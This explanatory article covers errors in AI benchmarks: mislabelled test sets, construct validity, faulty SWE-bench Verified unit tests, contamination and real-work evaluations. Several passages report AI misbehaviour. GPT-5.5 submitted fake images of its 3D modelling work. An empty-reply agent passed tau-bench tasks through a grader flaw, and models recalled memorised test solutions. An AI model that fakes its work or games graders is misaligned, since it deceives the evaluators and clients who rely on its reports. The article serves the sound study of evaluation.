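3. The program flags that number of items, starting with those where the model most strongly prefers another label. If an image has the label "cheetah" and the model gives "cheetah" 5% and "tiger" 90%, the margin is 0.05 − 0.90 = −0.85.
4. Five online workers look at each flagged item (or, for the two largest sets, at each item in a sample). If fewer than three agree with the original label, it counts as an error.

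On average, 51% of the flagged items that the workers checked were errors.

| Test set | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
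| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 10.12% |

The true rates are higher because the workers saw only flagged items. When experts examined 1,000 ImageNet images that the program had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which puts the total nearer 20% than 6%. But in more than half of those cases, a second label was also right. Whether that is an error depends on how many answers the test should accept per image. Northcutt and colleagues also found duplicate images in Caltech-256, and pairs of ImageNet classes with the same name, such as "crane".

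Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 models on ImageNet as a whole, but it changed the ranking on the mislabelled images a lot. On those images, a large model called NASNet fell from first to 29th, and a small one called ResNet-18 rose from last to first. One explanation is that large models learn the labellers' habitual mistakes and get credit for repeating them when the test labels contain the same mistakes.

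The effect on a whole test depends on the share *N* of mislabelled items. A model's accuracy by the corrected labels is

(1 − *N*) × *a* + *N* × *c*,

where *a* is its accuracy on the items that were right all along and *c* its accuracy on the corrected ones. Suppose a large model has *a* = 80% and *c* = 30%, and a small one has *a* = 76% and *c* = 70%. The large model is better if *N* is 3%, but the small one overtakes it once *N* passes about 9%. In the real experiment, the team raised *N* by removing correctly labelled images, and ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when *N* rose from 2.9% to 9%.

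The reversal is probably somewhat exaggerated. For ImageNet, the team used ResNet-50 to flag images, and the corrected group included only flagged images for which workers chose the label ResNet-50 had predicted. This gave ResNet-50 a built-in advantage on those images, which ResNet-18 may share because its design is similar.

### Audits of language model tests

Language model benchmarks contain mistakes too. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* cites earlier research that found 88 flawed questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. The lab's method flags questions with anomalous patterns of right and wrong answers across many models, such as questions that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then comments on these questions, and human experts decide whether they are flawed. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. The method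 could still miss an error in the answer key if most models give the same wrong answer.

Corrections can matter more here than they did for ImageNet. According to Stanford (2025), DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before one benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards, probably because leading models have similar scores on established tests. If ten models each miss between 3% and 6% of the questions, and 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, the faulty questions can largely determine the ranking.

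Many newer tests use a program instead of an answer key to check the model's work, and the program can reject good work or accept bad work. On τ-bench, a test for AI agents, an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the tasks, because some requests were deliberately impossible and the grader counted an empty reply as success.

Careful checking reduces these faults but doesn't eliminate them. People spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and its developers had an AI agent try to cheat on every task. *Every benchmark is broken* still reports gaps, found by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well each task's checks covered its instructions. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research organisation Epoch AI recently graded one benchmark as "Verified" and three as "Flawed", and lacked the information to judge four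 others.

### What a score is evidence for

A test with a perfect answer key can still be a poor measure of the skill it is used to assess. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that a score on these questions would not predict how well a language model does arithmetic with larger numbers.

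The problem is *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where a "construct" is something like intelligence that nobody can measure directly. Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into three parts. For GSM8K, the *phenomenon* is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the *task* is answering school word problems, and the *metric* is the share of answers that exactly match the key. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. The same questions can therefore be more fit for a narrow claim than for a broad one.

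To see how common such problems are, Bean and colleagues collected 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that each introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a set of questions about each one. These are some of the results:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
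| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested (among papers that give one) | 47.8% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| The developers chose at least some items at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| The developers chose all items for convenience | 12.3% |
| The paper compares models with statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% |
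| The paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

An audit of the answer keys would have found none of these weaknesses. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because most papers had only one main reviewer. For 46 papers that got a second full review, agreement between reviewers, corrected for chance, was 0.52, about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. The review also left out tests that companies release without peer review.

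One way to check construct validity is to compare several tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different mathematics benchmarks should rise and fall together across models (*convergent validity*). They should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). The simplest model treats a score as

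*x* = *λF* + *e*,

where *F* is the hidden ability, *λ* is how strongly the test reflects it, and *e* is everything else, including faults in the test. If the scores and *F* are on a standard scale and the *e* terms are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their *λ*s. Two mathematics tests with *λ*s of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. If a history test correlates with both just as strongly, all three probably measure something broader than mathematics.

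A hospital uses test results to make claims about patients, which is why the AI Act requires test data as well as training data to be sufficiently representative.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a coding test from 2023, uses problems that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects have already solved. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the repair, and has to change the code. It doesn't see the *unit tests*, small programs that check whether the repair works and whether anything else has broken. A problem counts as solved only if the changed code passes all of these tests.

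Some of these unit tests rejected good repairs, and some descriptions left out what the unit tests required. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 developers took part. The review improved the benchmark's intrinsic quality, since a reviewer can see that a unit test doesn't match its description without knowing which model will be tested.

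In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

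- **Narrow unit tests (35.5%)** accept only one way of writing the repair. One of them requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions.
- **Wide unit tests (18.8%)** check for things outside the description. In one case, the original repair had fixed three bugs and the unit tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.
- **Other faults (5.1%)** fit neither group.

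The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which were ones o3 had trouble solving. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the whole test, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If a model could solve none of the 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, only three points above the record at the time.

OpenAI also found that some models had inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required an "edit_only" parameter, which its description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1.

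OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the problems and solutions and had it question three other models for 15 turns per problem, to test what they had memorised. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem for some problems. Gemini did this for one problem when given only its ID. OpenAI published examples but no count, so it is unclear how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised.

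### A fault between the test and the model

*Contamination* of a test means that its questions or answers were in a model's training data. A narrow unit test is a fault in the dataset that can affect any model whose correct repair differs from the one the test expects. Contamination also depends on the model. The same 500 problems could be a fair test for a model that wasn't trained on these projects, but not for one that was trained on the solutions. If two hospitals with identical patients used the same test set for the same purpose, but on different companies' models, one could get a sound result and the other a worthless one.

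| Fault | Example | Where the fault lies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow unit test | The name "get_annotation" | In the test set | Rewrite the unit test |
| Contamination | A model recalls "edit_only" | Between the test set and one model | Use new or secret problems |
| Weak construct validity | Repairs to 12 Python projects as evidence of programming ability in general | Between the test set and the claim | Broaden the test or narrow the claim |

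The faults can also interact. A model that has memorized the original repair can supply the function name that a narrow unit test requires, and OpenAI found evidence that this kind of knowledge helps models on problems they have seen. Problems that once lowered every model's score unfairly can therefore later inflate the scores of some models. A score well above 84% would suggest memorization more than skill.

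Bean and colleagues add that repeatedly tuning methods to a popular benchmark has much the same effect, even if nobody trains on its questions. They recommend keeping some questions secret, although outsiders cannot then audit those questions for errors. They also recommend adding a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to keep the test out of their training data.

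A model's SWE-bench Verified score also depends on the *scaffold*, the program that gives the model its tools. The Decoder reports that changing the scaffold can shift the score by up to 11 percentage points, nearly twice the six-point rise that prompted OpenAI's audit.

### Tests closer to paid work

Some developers have tried to improve construct validity by testing models on real jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects, such as architectural plans, animations and data analysis. A professional had completed each one, in a median of 11.5 hours and for a median price of $200. Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects where the majority says yes. The researchers keep 230 of the projects secret to prevent contamination.

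Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether an AI's code is good enough for a software project's maintainers to accept. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and the marking criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution scores zero if it fails an essential criterion and otherwise receives a weighted total, so an average score of 49% does not mean that maintainers would accept 49% of the solutions.

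Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these scores as of November 2026:

| Model | Remote Labor Index | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | No result | 41.1% |

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best score was 2.5%, so progress has been very fast. The two tests measure different things. Opus 5.5 comes close to Fable 5.2 on code but completes only about half as many freelance projects. The gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the index is about one project, which could easily be chance.

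FrontierCode deliberately checks for some things that the instructions leave out, as the wide unit tests in SWE-bench Verified did by accident. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the model should fix both. Cognition argues that a good developer would infer this from the instructions and the code, whereas nobody could infer the name "get_annotation". An unstated requirement like the second bug fix would be a fault in a test of following instructions, but it belongs in a test of working without supervision. So whether grading is "broken" sometimes depends on the test's purpose, even though broken grading looks like an intrinsic fault.

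In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix the project adopted. Reviewers often found that the project's fix had missed an edge case, so work that real developers accepted is not always a reliable ground truth. The changes may also reduce the benefit to a model of having memorised the original fix.

These tests take many hours of human work to write and grade. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes the first version, whose 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours to write. Grading one model on the 230 secret freelance projects takes about 130 hours, with three judges per project and an average of 11.4 minutes per judgement. AI graders would reduce this work, but they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of its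 work, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model.

Human graders may also be unreliable. Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed 94.4% of the time. But nearly every project failed at the time, and two graders who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. The team expects agreement to fall as the AI's work gets harder to judge.

Coverage also suffers. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the freelance platform that supplied most of the projects. It excludes jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting weeks for a result. A model that scored 100% might therefore still be a poor tutor or project manager. FrontierCode covers only open-source software, whose maintainers may have different standards from a bank's.

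An organisation can avoid some of these gaps by testing models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models regular tasks from their workplace, Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round in which none of six models, some newer and some older, met the standard for an employee. The six included the two models that led Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. These results give Epoch AI more direct evidence than any public benchmark could, but a law firm would have to set its own tasks.
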